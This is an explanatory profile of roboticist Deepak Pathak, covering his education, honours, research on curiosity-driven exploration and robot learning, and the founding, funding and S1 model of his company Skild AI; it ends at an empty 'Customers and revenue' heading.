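# Deepak Pathak: career, research and public views

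## Who is Deepak Pathak, and what has his career been?

Deepak Pathak is a computer scientist who works on machines, mainly robots, that learn from their own data and experience instead of from human labels or hand-set goals. He is the Raj Reddy Associate Professor of Robotics at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Skild AI, a start-up in the same city that aims to build a single AI model to run any robot on any task. CMU Robotics Institute (2026) put the company's value at more than $14 billion in March 2026.

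Pathak earned his bachelor's degree in 2014 and his doctorate in 2019. He had a faculty post about a year later and started the company in 2023, when he was around thirty.

### From Kanpur to Berkeley

NVIDIA's *Deepak Pathak*, a short profile from his student years, gives his hometown as Bareilly, in the north Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. *Partnering with Skild* describes his schooling and was published by Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Skild and has a seat on its board. It says he stayed in a small town while other promising students left to prepare for national exams, and that he wrote programs on paper because he had limited time to run them at a local café.

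He earned a B.Tech. in computer science and engineering in 2014 from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur, one of India's elite engineering schools. IIT Kanpur's *Prof. Deepak Pathak* lists an Institute Gold Medal. Zender and Parikh (2024) write in *Skild AI*, a report for the venture firm Contrary, that the medal is for the highest academic performance in computer science. A biography that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences published for his 2019 talk also lists the award for best undergraduate thesis.

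Pathak started his first company, VisageMap, early in his career. It worked on facial recognition, and FaceFirst later bought it. FaceFirst sells facial recognition technology to shops, and Biometric Update reported that one of its products helps them catch fraudulent returns. Pathak founded VisageMap according to the MIT biography, but co-founded it according to Sequoia and to Zender and Parikh. Only Zender and Parikh date the sale to 2015. They also place the founding at Berkeley, where he arrived in 2014, so by their account the company lasted little more than a year. It is hard to judge how successful the sale was. Sequoia calls it an acqui-hire, which usually means that the buyer wanted the staff more than the product.

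Pathak also spent time at Microsoft and at Facebook before he finished his doctorate. The MIT biography mentions both stints without dates or duties, and they may well have been student internships.

Pathak did his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2014 to 2019, almost certainly in computer science. IIT Kanpur and the MIT biography both list that field, and NVIDIA placed him in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science. Lindahl (2024), in a CMU news item, instead called the degree a PhD in robotics.

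Pathak had two advisers, Alexei (Alyosha) Efros and Trevor Darrell. Efros is a computer-vision researcher best known for work on synthesising and transforming pictures, and he has long pressed his field to learn from raw images. Darrell's group helped bring deep learning into computer vision, partly through Caffe, a free software package that many laboratories used to train neural networks. With them, Pathak worked on self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on signals in the data itself instead of on labels that people write. For example, a model can learn by filling in a hidden part of a photograph, with the original patch as the correct answer.

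Facebook, NVIDIA and Snapchat gave him graduate fellowships during these years. In his third year, NVIDIA described his aim as building systems that learn "with minimal human supervision". These systems would first form a general visual picture of their surroundings and then use it to learn how to act.

To train agents to act, Pathak used a different method, reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent adjusts its policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into its next action, to collect more reward. Normally a person decides what earns reward, such as points in a game. The work that made Pathak well known, which Zender and Parikh date to 2017, instead used an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. The agent earns this reward by meeting situations it cannot yet predict, which is why the method is called "curiosity".

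By March 2019 he was looking for a faculty job. He gave nearly the same talk at MIT and, as a faculty candidate, at the CMU Robotics Institute. In both, he argued that AI systems do the tasks people train them for but are "miserable" at generalising to anything else. He proposed letting an agent learn general skills with no outside goal and reuse them later, for example to tie knots in a rope or find its way around an office.

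Before becoming a professor, Pathak spent about a year as a researcher at Meta AI Research (then Facebook AI Research, or FAIR), where he collaborated with Jitendra Malik. Constellation Research's *Deepak Pathak*, a biography in his own words, also lists a visiting postdoc at Berkeley with Pieter Abbeel. Malik is a senior figure in computer vision who did foundational work on segmentation, the problem of dividing an image into the objects in it. Abbeel directs Berkeley's robot learning lab, works on robots that learn from human demonstrations and through reinforcement learning, and co-founded Covariant, which makes AI for warehouse robots.

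Only one of these four mentors came from robotics, Pathak's current field, and the other three came from computer vision, which makes him something of an outsider. Sequoia Capital sees that as an advantage. It says traditional roboticists gathered data specific to one task in one setting, whereas people from computer vision were used to learning from data at large scale.

### Carnegie Mellon and Skild AI

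Pathak joined CMU in 2020, according to YesPress' *Deepak Pathak*. YesPress is a weak source, but the date fits a doctorate in 2019 and a year at Facebook, and the university was calling him an assistant professor by 2022. He belongs to the Robotics Institute and is affiliated with the Machine Learning Department. Both are part of the university's computing school, which is now named after Kenneth C. Griffin, as the masthead of The Link's *Inside CMU's Robotics Innovation Center* (2026) shows.

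Pathak said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Murphy and Pathak Named 2022 DARPA Risers* that his group aims to build robots that perceive, understand and respond to their surroundings much as a person would. He said the group draws on developmental psychology and research on how children learn to move.

Physical robots are slow and they break, which makes it hard to use them for a method that needs many trials. Much of the group's work therefore uses simulation-to-real transfer, in which the researchers train a policy in a physics simulator and then run it on a physical robot. Sequoia links this work, in 2021 and 2022, to a Best Robotic System Award at the Conference on Robot Learning.

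In 2023 Pathak founded Skild AI with Abhinav Gupta, who had taught at the Robotics Institute since 2009. Both are IIT Kanpur graduates, and they had worked together at Facebook, according to the University of Maryland Department of Computer Science's *Softbank to invest $500 million in robotics startup Skild AI*. Zender and Parikh date the founding to 2023, and Sequoia had been a partner for nine months by July 2024, when Skild came out of stealth and announced its $300 million funding round. MIT Technology Review's *Deepak Pathak* gives that month as the company's launch.

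Skild is building a robot foundation model, a large model that learns from varied data and is meant to work for many robots and tasks. Some of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while the system records the movements. Zender and Parikh also mention millions of public videos.

In September 2026, Crow (2026) reported in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* that the company says its S1 software learns complex tasks from a single video. This ability is usually called in-context learning if the model learns the task from an example or recent experience in its input, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

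### His academic rank, and whether he still teaches

Pathak most likely became an associate professor at CMU between February 2025 and March 2026, though accounts of his rank conflict. IIT Kanpur introduces him as Raj Reddy Assistant Professor but, in the same document's list of honours, dates his appointment as Raj Reddy Associate Professor to 2024. That date looks wrong, because CMU still called him an assistant professor in September 2024, in Lindahl's news item, and in February 2025, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Computer Science Faculty Members Named 2025 Sloan Research Fellows*. The Robotics Institute was calling him an associate professor by March 2026, and Lindahl (2026) used the same title that June.

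The year 2024 may mark Pathak's appointment to the chair named after Raj Reddy. The university called him an assistant professor in 2022, and his title included Reddy's name by September 2024.

CMU's web listings do not narrow the dates further, because they are evidently out of date. The CMU Robotics Institute's *Research Hub* still had the old title in July 2026, after both news items with the new one. His Robotics Institute faculty page had "Assistant" in September 2025, but it may have been out of date too. The same lag probably explains why New India Abroad's *Deepak Pathak bags 2026 PAMI Young Researcher Award* (2026) calls him an assistant professor.

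It is less clear whether he still teaches. Zender and Parikh wrote in November 2024 that he and Gupta were "former professors" who had left their academic teaching positions to build Skild. Pathak has kept his professorship, so "former" is wrong in his case. CMU described him as leading the Pathak Research Group in both of its 2026 news items. He also continues to publish. ML Anthology's *Pathak, Deepak* lists 82 publications, including two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

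Pathak could still be on leave from teaching, though CMU mentions no leave in either news item. A professor can keep the title and run a research group without teaching courses, which would be ordinary for someone who also runs a large company. Zender and Parikh may therefore be right about his teaching, even though they are wrong about his post.

### Honours

Pathak received the PAMI Young Researcher Award in June 2026, probably the award that best reflects his standing among other researchers. The technical committee on pattern analysis and machine intelligence (PAMI) of the IEEE, an engineering society, gives it for work in computer vision to people within seven years of their PhD. Pathak finished his PhD in 2019, so he was near the end of his eligibility.

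Lindahl writes that Pathak won the prize for his work on AI systems that learn from images, videos and experience without relying solely on human labels, his use of curiosity to make systems explore, and his later work on robots that adapt to unfamiliar places. The prize is $3,000 and a plaque. Pathak shared it with Vincent Sitzmann of MIT. New India Abroad notes that Gupta won it in 2016, so both of Skild's founders have now received it.

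MIT Technology Review put Pathak on its Innovators Under 35 list in 2024, when he was 31. Its editors screen the nominations and a panel of judges considers the semifinalists. The magazine credited him with robots that adapt on the fly. He had trained them in deliberately unrealistic simulations, with bizarre terrain and random changes, so that they had to learn to adjust. The magazine also cited his robots that watch YouTube videos of people doing a task and then practise it.

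Several other honours are closer to research funding, and for these the stated reasons tend to be general:

- **Okawa award, 2022.** Pathak was one of seven professors in the United States to receive a research grant that year from the Okawa Foundation for Information and Telecommunications, according to IIT Kanpur's *Alumni News*, which gives no reason specific to his work.
- **Sloan Research Fellowship, 2025.** The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation chose 126 early-career researchers from a field that usually exceeds a thousand nominees. The fellowship pays $75,000 over two years and recognises creativity, innovation and research accomplishments, as Carnegie Mellon University explains.
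- **Office of Naval Research Young Investigator Award, 2026.** This one goes to early-career academics whose work shows exceptional promise for the US Navy and Marine Corps. The CMU Robotics Institute reported that 23 professors would share $17 million, an average of about $740,000 each, which makes it much the largest of the three if his share is typical. His project concerns AI that learns to reason by exploring open-ended surroundings.

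The defence research agency DARPA also chose him for its 2022 class of Risers, a group of early-career researchers who present their work at a symposium. IIT Kanpur lists his faculty research awards from Google, Samsung, Sony and GoodAI, along with best-paper awards and recognitions at leading computer vision and robotics conferences.

IIT Kanpur gave him its Young Alumnus Award at its Foundation Day on 2 November 2022, alongside the biologist Mohit Kumar Jolly, according to Education21's *IIT Kanpur honours Neha Verma and another 17 alumni* (2022). Sequoia says he was the youngest person to win it. The award is for alumni under 40 who have contributed significantly and achieved outstanding recognition in their careers, according to the IIT Kanpur Alumni Association's *Young Alumnus Awardees 2023*. The association seems to have confused him with someone else, because its entry for Pathak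 lists him as a 2004 graduate working for Google in Bengaluru.

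## What did his research on curiosity and robot learning find?

Pathak's research found that an agent can learn to explore, and to play parts of a video game, when its only reward is its failure to predict what happens next. The method worked well in simulated worlds but was much harder to use on physical robots. For walking robots, he and his colleagues went back to human-designed rewards.

In his Berkeley thesis, *Learning to Generalize via Self-Supervised Prediction*, Pathak proposed that systems learn through prediction instead of outside goals. The system predicts some part of its own experience and learns from the error.

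### Filling in missing pictures

Pathak's early work on prediction involved no agent. In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to fill in missing regions of photographs. An encoder turns the visible part of the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a decoder turns those features into the missing pixels. The missing regions were large, so copying from nearby pixels was not enough. In a picture of a building, for example, the network might have to supply an entire window.

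The researchers then used the encoder as the starting point for an ordinary image classifier. It scored 56.5%, against 53.3% for a network that started from random numbers and 78.2% for one first trained on more than a million labelled images. Training by filling in holes closed only about an eighth of that gap. It closed about a third of the gap on segmentation, but in 2016 this kind of self-supervision was still far less effective than training on human labels.

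### Curiosity as prediction error

An agent rewarded only for reaching its final goal learns nothing until it gets there by luck. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak and his Berkeley co-authors Pulkit Agrawal, Efros and Darrell addressed this by adding an intrinsic reward for situations that the agent predicts badly.

The researchers wanted the agent to ignore anything that it cannot affect and that cannot affect it. An agent that predicts the next image pixel by pixel doesn't do this. In front of a tree on a windy day, it can't predict where each leaf will be, so its reward for prediction errors never fades.

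Their solution begins with an encoder, which turns each view of the game into 288 features. An inverse model takes the features from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder and the inverse model train together, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps with that guess. Blowing leaves do not help, so it has no reason to keep them. A forward model then takes the current features and the chosen action and predicts the next features. Its error sets the reward:

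reward = (η / 2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers, and η is a constant that sets the size of the reward.

Suppose there are only two features and η is 1. The agent opens a door for the first time. The forward model predicts (1, 0), but the actual features are (3, 1). The errors are 2 and 1, their squares add up to 5, and the reward is 2.5. After several more visits the model predicts (2.5, 1). The squared error is now 0.25 and the reward is 0.125, a twentieth of what it was. The agent can now earn more by going somewhere else. (In practice the encoder is also changing during training, so the decline is less tidy.)

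The policy learns to maximise the sum of this reward and any outside reward. The first test was in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooter game Doom. The agent had to find a vest, the only source of outside reward, in a map of nine rooms. The researchers varied the difficulty by moving the agent's starting point.

When the best route to the vest was about 270 steps long, the standard learning algorithm never found it, while the same algorithm with curiosity found it every time. VIME, an earlier exploration method, averaged 46%, though another group measured that figure using a different learning algorithm. From 350 steps away, the agent with curiosity got a perfect score in 66% of runs, which probably means two out of three, since the researchers plotted three runs for each method.

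Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* with no outside reward. It still crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest that dying early kept the agent in scenes it could already predict, so it earned more curiosity reward by staying alive. It never got past a pit 38% of the way through the level. Crossing the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

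Some of what the agent learned carried over to later levels, but the results were uneven:

- **Level 2** has night-time colours, and the agent barely moved there at first, covering an average distance of 32. After more training with curiosity it reached 466. An agent that trained only on Level 2 reached 400 in the same time, and 456 with more than twice as much training. Learning Level 1 first was mainly a head start.
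- **Level 3** looks more like Level 1, and the agent covered 319 with no further training. An agent that trained only on Level 3 managed 42 at best.

More training on Level 3 made the experienced agent worse, and its distance fell to 97. The agent could not get past a certain point, and everything before that point had become predictable, so it received almost no reward and its policy decayed. The researchers compared this to boredom. It is a weakness in the method, because an agent can lose a skill once it stops producing surprises.

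### The noisy television

The main objection to this kind of curiosity is that some things never become predictable. In the usual example, an agent rewarded for prediction errors could watch television static forever.

The 2017 experiments tested an easy version of this problem. The researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, and the agent still found the vest, because the noise had nothing to do with its actions and the encoder could discard it. The problem is harder if the agent holds the remote control and each press brings up a random picture. The change of picture then helps identify the action, so training favors an encoder that keeps it, but the forward model can never predict the next picture.

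Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) built this trap in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, both at OpenAI, shared lead authorship with Pathak. They put a television in a virtual maze, gave the agent an action that changed the channel, and placed a reward at the far end of the maze. The television drastically slowed learning, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the reward reliably.

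The rest of the study was more encouraging. It covered 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, mostly with curiosity as the only reward. The researchers hid the signal that a game had ended, since an agent can score well in some games merely by trying to stay alive. The agent beat random play in 75% of the Atari games, but random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games the agent did worse. It discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, with far more training than in 2017.

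Burda and colleagues replaced the 2017 design's trained encoder with one whose weights were random and never changed, and the agent still beat random play in 70% of the Atari games. The inverse model therefore seems to have mattered less than the 2017 experiments implied, at least in visually simple games, although its features carried over better to new *Mario* levels than the random ones did.

A year later, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) presented a fix for the television problem in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*. Dhiraj Gandhi was at CMU, and Gupta, Pathak's future co-founder, was at CMU and Facebook. The method uses five forward models instead of one and rewards the agent when their predictions disagree. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of the predictions, meaning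 the average squared distance between each prediction and the mean of all five.

In an unfamiliar place, the models have little data and their predictions differ. With enough data the predictions converge, even when the outcome is random. Suppose the television shows either 0 or 10, with equal chances. A single model learns to predict the average, 5, and is wrong by 5 every time, so a reward based on error never fades. Five models would all learn to predict 5, so the reward for disagreement falls to zero.

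The experiments mostly supported this. The new reward did about as well as prediction error in the maze without a television and better in the maze with one. It also did better in Atari games where the controls sometimes repeated the previous action at random.

The second advantage was speed. The agent can compute the disagreement before it acts, so training can adjust the policy directly through the five models instead of estimating by trial and error which actions earn reward. That made it practical to try the method on a real robot arm. After 700 interactions, the arm touched objects it had never seen in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error.

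In the last comparison, Pathak and colleagues changed both the reward and how they trained the policy, so it is hard to tell how much the disagreement itself contributed. Touching an object also doesn't show that a robot can do something useful with it. The method worked only over short sequences of actions, because predicting further ahead was too difficult.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) describes an agent that learns a compact model of its surroundings and practises inside it. The agent can then look for disagreement among its predictions along imagined sequences of actions, without taking each step in the real environment.

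### Walking robots and hand-made rewards

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a walking robot entirely in simulation. Ashish Kumar and Jitendra Malik were at Berkeley, and Zipeng Fu and Pathak were at CMU. They tested the method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, on the A1, a fairly cheap four-legged robot from Unitree.

This method uses a reward the researchers wrote by hand instead of curiosity. The reward has ten terms, which favour forward movement and penalise wasted effort, hard footfalls, slipping and so on. When the researchers applied the full penalties from the start, the robot learned to stand still, so they had to begin with tiny penalties and raise them gradually. This is a fair example of why Pathak had wanted to avoid hand-set goals.

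The robot's control system has two parts. One, the base policy, chooses the joint positions 100 times a second. In simulation, it receives information that a real robot would not have, such as the friction of the ground, the weight on the robot's back and the strength of each motor. An encoder compresses 17 such values into eight, which the policy uses to adjust the robot's walk.

On the real robot, an adaptation module estimates those eight numbers ten times a second, using the last half second of movements and commands. If a leg moves less than expected after a command, the difference indicates something about the ground or the load. The module learns to make these estimates in simulation, where the correct numbers are available, so nobody has to label anything.

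The team put the system on the robot with no further training. The robot walked on sand, mud and tall vegetation without failing. It succeeded in 80% of trials across a cement pile and a pile of pebbles, and in 70% of trials down the steps of a hiking trail, although its training had included no stairs. It crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and carried up to 12 kg, about its own weight. Many of the indoor figures come from only five trials.

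Adaptation's contribution is clearer in the simulated tests, where the full system succeeded 73.5% of the time, against 52.1% without the adaptation module. A policy given the true conditions reached 76.2%, so the module provided most of the benefit of having that information.

The robot also could not see, and sudden drops or obstructed legs sometimes made it fall. Ananye Agarwal later worked with Kumar, Malik and Pathak on walking robots that use a camera to adjust to the terrain ahead.

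### Human videos and a cheaper hand

Because exploration was slow, the group had robot arms and hands learn from people first. In *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild*, Bahl, Gupta and Pathak (2022) describe a robot that starts from a single video of a person doing a task and then improves through practice. They demonstrated the method on 20 tasks.

Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023) turned to internet video in *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*. Existing software finds when a hand touches an object, and a model learns to predict where the hand will make contact and how it will move afterwards. A robot can use both predictions even though its body is different from a human's. Across eight tasks, data that the robot collected this way led to an average success rate of 57%, compared with 25% for the next best method.

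Shikhar Bahl, Russell Mendonca and their co-authors also tried it with a form of curiosity, giving the robot an intrinsic reward for changing the positions of objects. Starting from the predictions, the robot found useful outcomes three to ten times as often as with random exploration or an earlier video method. Curiosity was much more practical once human behaviour had narrowed down what was worth trying. In *Structured World Models from Human Videos*, a follow-up the same year, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) trained a predictive model on human videos and refined it with robot data. Their robots learned manipulation skills in under 30 minutes of interaction.

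Good robot hands were too expensive for most laboratories. *LEAP Hand* (Shaw, Agarwal and Pathak, 2023) presented a design that costs $2,000 and takes under four hours to assemble, compared with about $16,000 for the popular Allegro Hand. Kenneth Shaw and his colleagues hung a 2 kg weight from one of the LEAP Hand's fingertips for an hour, a test the Allegro was too weak to complete. *Bimanual Dexterity for Complex Tasks* (2024) describes a second version that is closer to human size, has flexible skin and a palm that bends, and can move in 21 independent ways instead of 16.

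### One policy for many bodies

RMA worked for one model of robot. By 2025 the aim was a single policy that could control robots it had not been trained on, and *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) came close to that for walking and rolling. Min Liu, Pathak and Ananye Agarwal all listed Skild AI as their affiliation.

LocoFormer is a control policy trained in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, with two or four legs and with or without wheels. The policy isn't given a description of the body it controls, so it has to infer this from the results of its movements, and half a second of history is too short for that. LocoFormer uses Transformer-XL, a type of neural network that processes experience in segments and carries information over from earlier ones. A six-layer version could draw on up to 18 seconds of history.

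The robot also keeps its memory after a fall. During training it gets several attempts in a row, and the policy learns to maximise the reward over all of them. In this form of in-context learning, a failed first attempt can be useful if it helps with the next.

It was tested in simulation on ten existing robot designs that it had not trained on. The scores below measure how far each robot got towards a goal, where 1 is best. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, is one of the hardest to control.

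| Method | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Short memory, but given the robot's body plan | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Older type of memory network (GRU), same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Separate policy trained for each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on physical robots with damage that was not part of its training. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it learned to walk on the other three legs within two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds and then began to walk with large swings of its thighs. These demonstrations are impressive, but they have no reported success rates, so the simulated scores are firmer evidence.

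Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot, or about 1/200 as much per body when divided among 100,000 bodies. But people still had to design the range of robots, and they again wrote the reward by hand, with terms for following speed commands, staying upright and saving effort. LocoFormer shows that a policy can adapt to a new body without labels or retraining, but not that a robot can do without goals that people set.

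### Exploration again, now for reasoning

Pathak returned to intrinsic reward in his work on language models. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions without giving them the answers. They rewarded each model for its own confidence, measured by how strongly it favoured each word it wrote. This is nearly the opposite of a curiosity reward, which sends an agent towards uncertainty.

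Training for confidence raised one seven-billion-parameter model's score from 11% to 27% on a hard school mathematics competition. Part of the gain in such experiments has little to do with confidence. The same model's average over five tests rose from about 50% to 58%, but random rewards also raised it to 53%. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, a rival proposal also from 2025, reports the more serious problem that training for confidence can make a model repeat itself. One small model eventually produced the same character whatever the question. Prabhudesai and colleagues got better average results than the rival method in their own comparison, so training for confidence can work, but it may be fragile in long runs or with weak models.

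*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), by Lili Chen, Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues, stayed closer to the original idea of curiosity. In it, a model writes its own problems and then solves them. In mathematics, it answers each problem several times and treats the most common answer as correct. The model earns a reward for writing a problem only if its answers are neither all the same nor all different, which pushes it towards problems at the edge of its ability.

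A small model improved from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. For the equations, rewarding correct formatting alone raised the score to 55%, so most of the gain may have come from better formatting. The majority answer can also be wrong, in which case the model learns its own mistake. Programming allows a better check because the model can run its solutions against tests, although it writes those tests too. Its programming score rose from 32% to 39%.

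Pathak won the 2026 award for his naval research project, "Learning To Reason via Exploration in the Open World". According to the CMU Robotics Institute, it concerns AI models that explore on their own, supervise their own reasoning and keep adapting, instead of relying only on fixed datasets. The tasks range from digital to physical, and possible uses include disaster-response robots and autonomous transport. The project is close to what he proposed in his thesis, but adds reasoning to the skills an agent should learn by exploring.

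## How was Skild AI founded, and what has it built?

Skild AI sells its robot foundation model, the Skild Brain, as software for robots made mostly by other companies. The business is growing quickly, but Skild has not shown how often its newest model, S1, finishes a long job without human help.

### Two professors in Pittsburgh

Abhinav Gupta, Pathak's fellow professor and co-founder, works on computer vision and robot learning. He finished his doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2009. In 2018, he joined Facebook's new AI laboratory in Pittsburgh and kept his university post, as Carnegie Mellon University announced at the time. He became the founding research lead of Facebook's robotics group and, according to his RAISE Summit biography, has also worked at Google and AI2, a non-profit AI institute.

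Gupta and Pathak had talked about starting a company for a decade, according to Sequoia Capital. Gupta says in The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026) that he left Meta in 2023 because researchers had stopped showing him videos of their robots and started showing him the robots working live. Skild is based in Pittsburgh, where both founders taught, and also has an office in the San Francisco Bay Area. CMU has since invested in the company.

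Pathak is chief executive and Gupta is president, but they do not appear to divide the work strictly. According to his biography, Gupta focuses on building the general-purpose model, and both men speak publicly about research and customers.

### The money

Skild raised its first $14.5 million in a seed round co-led by Lightspeed and Sequoia, according to Lightspeed's *Skild is bringing Generative AI to the real world* (2024). The round probably took place in the autumn of 2023. Sequoia's partner met the founders on a Thursday and had a deal by the following Tuesday.

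The $300 million Series A followed in July 2024 and valued the company at $1.5 billion. Skild AI's *Announcing our $300M Series A Funding* (2024) names Lightspeed, Coatue, SoftBank and Jeff Bezos's investment firm as the leaders of the round. Digital Watch's *Nvidia and Samsung invest in Skild AI, boosting robotics innovation* mistakenly dates the round to 2023, the year the company was founded.

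The terms of Skild's 2025 funding round are less clear. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, Samsung Plan Investments in Robotics Startup Skild AI* (2025) reported in June that the round would value Skild at about $4.5 billion, with $25 million from NVIDIA and $10 million from Samsung. Digital Watch adds $100 million from SoftBank. Reuters' *SoftBank, Nvidia looking to invest in Skild AI at $14 billion valuation* later described a $500 million round at a $4.7 billion valuation. Szkutak's *Robotics software maker Skild AI hits $14B valuation* (2026) reported that Skild had not disclosed the round's exact size by January 2026.

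That month Skild raised $1.4 billion at a valuation of more than $14 billion. SoftBank led the round, and Skild AI's *Announcing Series C* (2026) lists NVIDIA's venture fund, Macquarie Capital and Bezos among the other investors.

Skild AI has probably raised over $2 billion, though published totals differ, most likely because some leave out the 2025 round. The other three rounds add up to about $1.71 billion, close to the "nearly $1.7 billion" that Wessling (2026) gives in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*. Including the 2025 round would add $500 million and bring the total to about $2.2 billion, which fits the "over $2 billion" that Crow reports.

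### One model for many bodies

Robot makers have usually needed separate software for each machine and each job. Gupta argues that no single task or type of robot produces enough data to train a good model. Skild therefore trains one model on data pooled from many tasks and types of robot.

SiliconANGLE's *Robot software startup Skild AI raises $1.4B round backed by Nvidia* (2026) describes a model with two modules. One analyzes the task and issues general instructions, and the other, which is much faster, turns those into details such as joint angles. The model was trained on more than 100,000 simulated robot bodies, much as LocoFormer was.

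In a 2025 press release, Skild AI said it fine-tunes the general model and distils it (compresses it into a smaller one) to suit each deployment, so customers don't necessarily run identical software. "One brain" therefore seems to mean a shared model from which Skild makes specialised versions.

Skild AI sells its software partly through robot manufacturers, and is working with ABB Robotics and Universal Robots to build it into their machines. A model that works on imprecise hardware could make robots much cheaper. NVIDIA says the Skild Brain has run on systems costing $4,000 to $15,000, compared with more than $250,000 for conventional customised ones.

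### Where the data comes from

Language models learned from text already on the internet, but no comparable collection of robot experience exists. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* estimates that everyone on Earth would need years to record 100 trillion examples.

Skild uses four main sources instead. The ratings below come from Skild AI's *Introducing S1*.

| Source | Closeness to the real robot | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
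|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Capture gloves and similar devices | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Video from a person's viewpoint | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

Teleoperation records exactly what a robot sensed and did, but it is slow. Capture gloves record a person's hands directly, which is somewhat faster, but a hand differs from a robot gripper. Video is plentiful and shows almost every human task, but it contains no robot commands.

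Gupta compares learning from video alone to watching Roger Federer and expecting to play like him. Robots can practice in simulation, including in bad conditions, but simulated physics never quite matches the real world. Pathak also described simulation to Wessling as very diverse, which is hard to reconcile with its low rating in the table. He may have meant that a simulator can vary friction or weight endlessly, while people still have to build each new scene.

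In January 2026, Skild was using simulation and video for the main training and teleoperation for later refinement. By August, it was combining all four data sources in the main training. Skild says it spends three dollars on checking quality for every dollar it spends on collecting data.

### S1 and the single video

Skild released S1, which relies on in-context learning, in August 2026. Its input, or prompt, is a video of a person doing the task.

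Developers usually teach a model a new task by steering a robot through it many times and training the model further on the recordings. Even a moderately complex task can need tens to hundreds of hours of this data. Skild AI also cites work by Steven Oh, Pathak and others, who found that with enough such data, a policy trained from scratch can match one that began as a foundation model. If that holds widely, a foundation model is mainly useful if it can learn a task without that much extra data.

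During S1's training, a demonstration was the only indication of what the robot should do. It could come from a different room, camera angle or body, so copying the movements would not work. The model had to infer the person's aim, match the objects in the video to those in front of the robot, and track its progress. Varied data matters because if every training scene with a cup had involved picking up the cup, the model could have done the task without using the video.

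Skild showed S1 potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit, jobs that lasted up to ten minutes and were absent from its training data. For the plant, the staff started recording at 9:16 pm and the robot started work at 9:27, after 22 minutes of preparing the scene. Pathak told Wessling that the pancake flip surprised the team so much that they searched millions of hours of data for any kind of flipping, and found none. In another test, the video showed a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water, so it used the cup.

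Demonstrations like these are weak evidence of reliability, because a successful clip looks the same whether the robot works 10% or 99% of the time. Skild itself makes this point in *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, a company essay from September 2026.

In a more informative, controlled comparison, Skild AI trained two kinds of model on the same data with the same computing power. One took a video as its prompt and the other a written instruction. With 1,000 hours of data, written instructions did better on familiar tasks, by 53% to 43%. With more data, video prompts did better, though only moderately so on familiar tasks. At 100,000 hours, video prompts scored 66% on unfamiliar tasks and written instructions scored 9%. In *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, Popa (2026) gives S1's score on familiar tasks as 96%.

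The researchers then trained the language-prompted model further on the unfamiliar tasks, with up to 2,000 teleoperated examples. They estimated by interpolation that it needed about 380 to match the result from a single video. With all 2,000 it reached 86%. NVIDIA estimates that collecting 380 examples takes 50 to 100 hours, so 2,000 would take roughly 260 to 530. Starting with a video takes very little work, but a customer who needs reliability would still have reason to collect more data.

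### What 66% means for a whole job

The percentages are average success rates for individual steps. When the robot failed a step, a person corrected the problem so that it could attempt the next one.

A complete job is much harder, because every step has to work. Suppose a job has ten independent steps and nobody helps the robot. If it succeeds at each step 66% of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.66^10, or about 1.6%. At 86% per step the chance is about 22%, and at 96% about 66%. To finish nine jobs out of ten, the robot would need a success rate of about 99% on every step.

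The 1.6% estimate may be too low, because S1 often tries again after a mistake. If each failed step got one more attempt with the same odds, the success rate per step would rise from 66% to 88%, and the chance of finishing would rise to about 29%. But Skild may already have counted second-try successes in the 66%.

Mossalgue, in *Skild's S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*, also concludes that S1's rate of unassisted completion is still unknown. DataNorth AI's *Skild AI launches S1* adds that the benchmark is internal and has no trial counts, error bars or outside model for comparison. The models compared were trained on only part of Skild's data, so S1 itself could perform better. The results are good evidence that a video is a better prompt than a sentence for unfamiliar tasks, but they don't show that S1 can do such tasks unsupervised.

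### Customers and revenue

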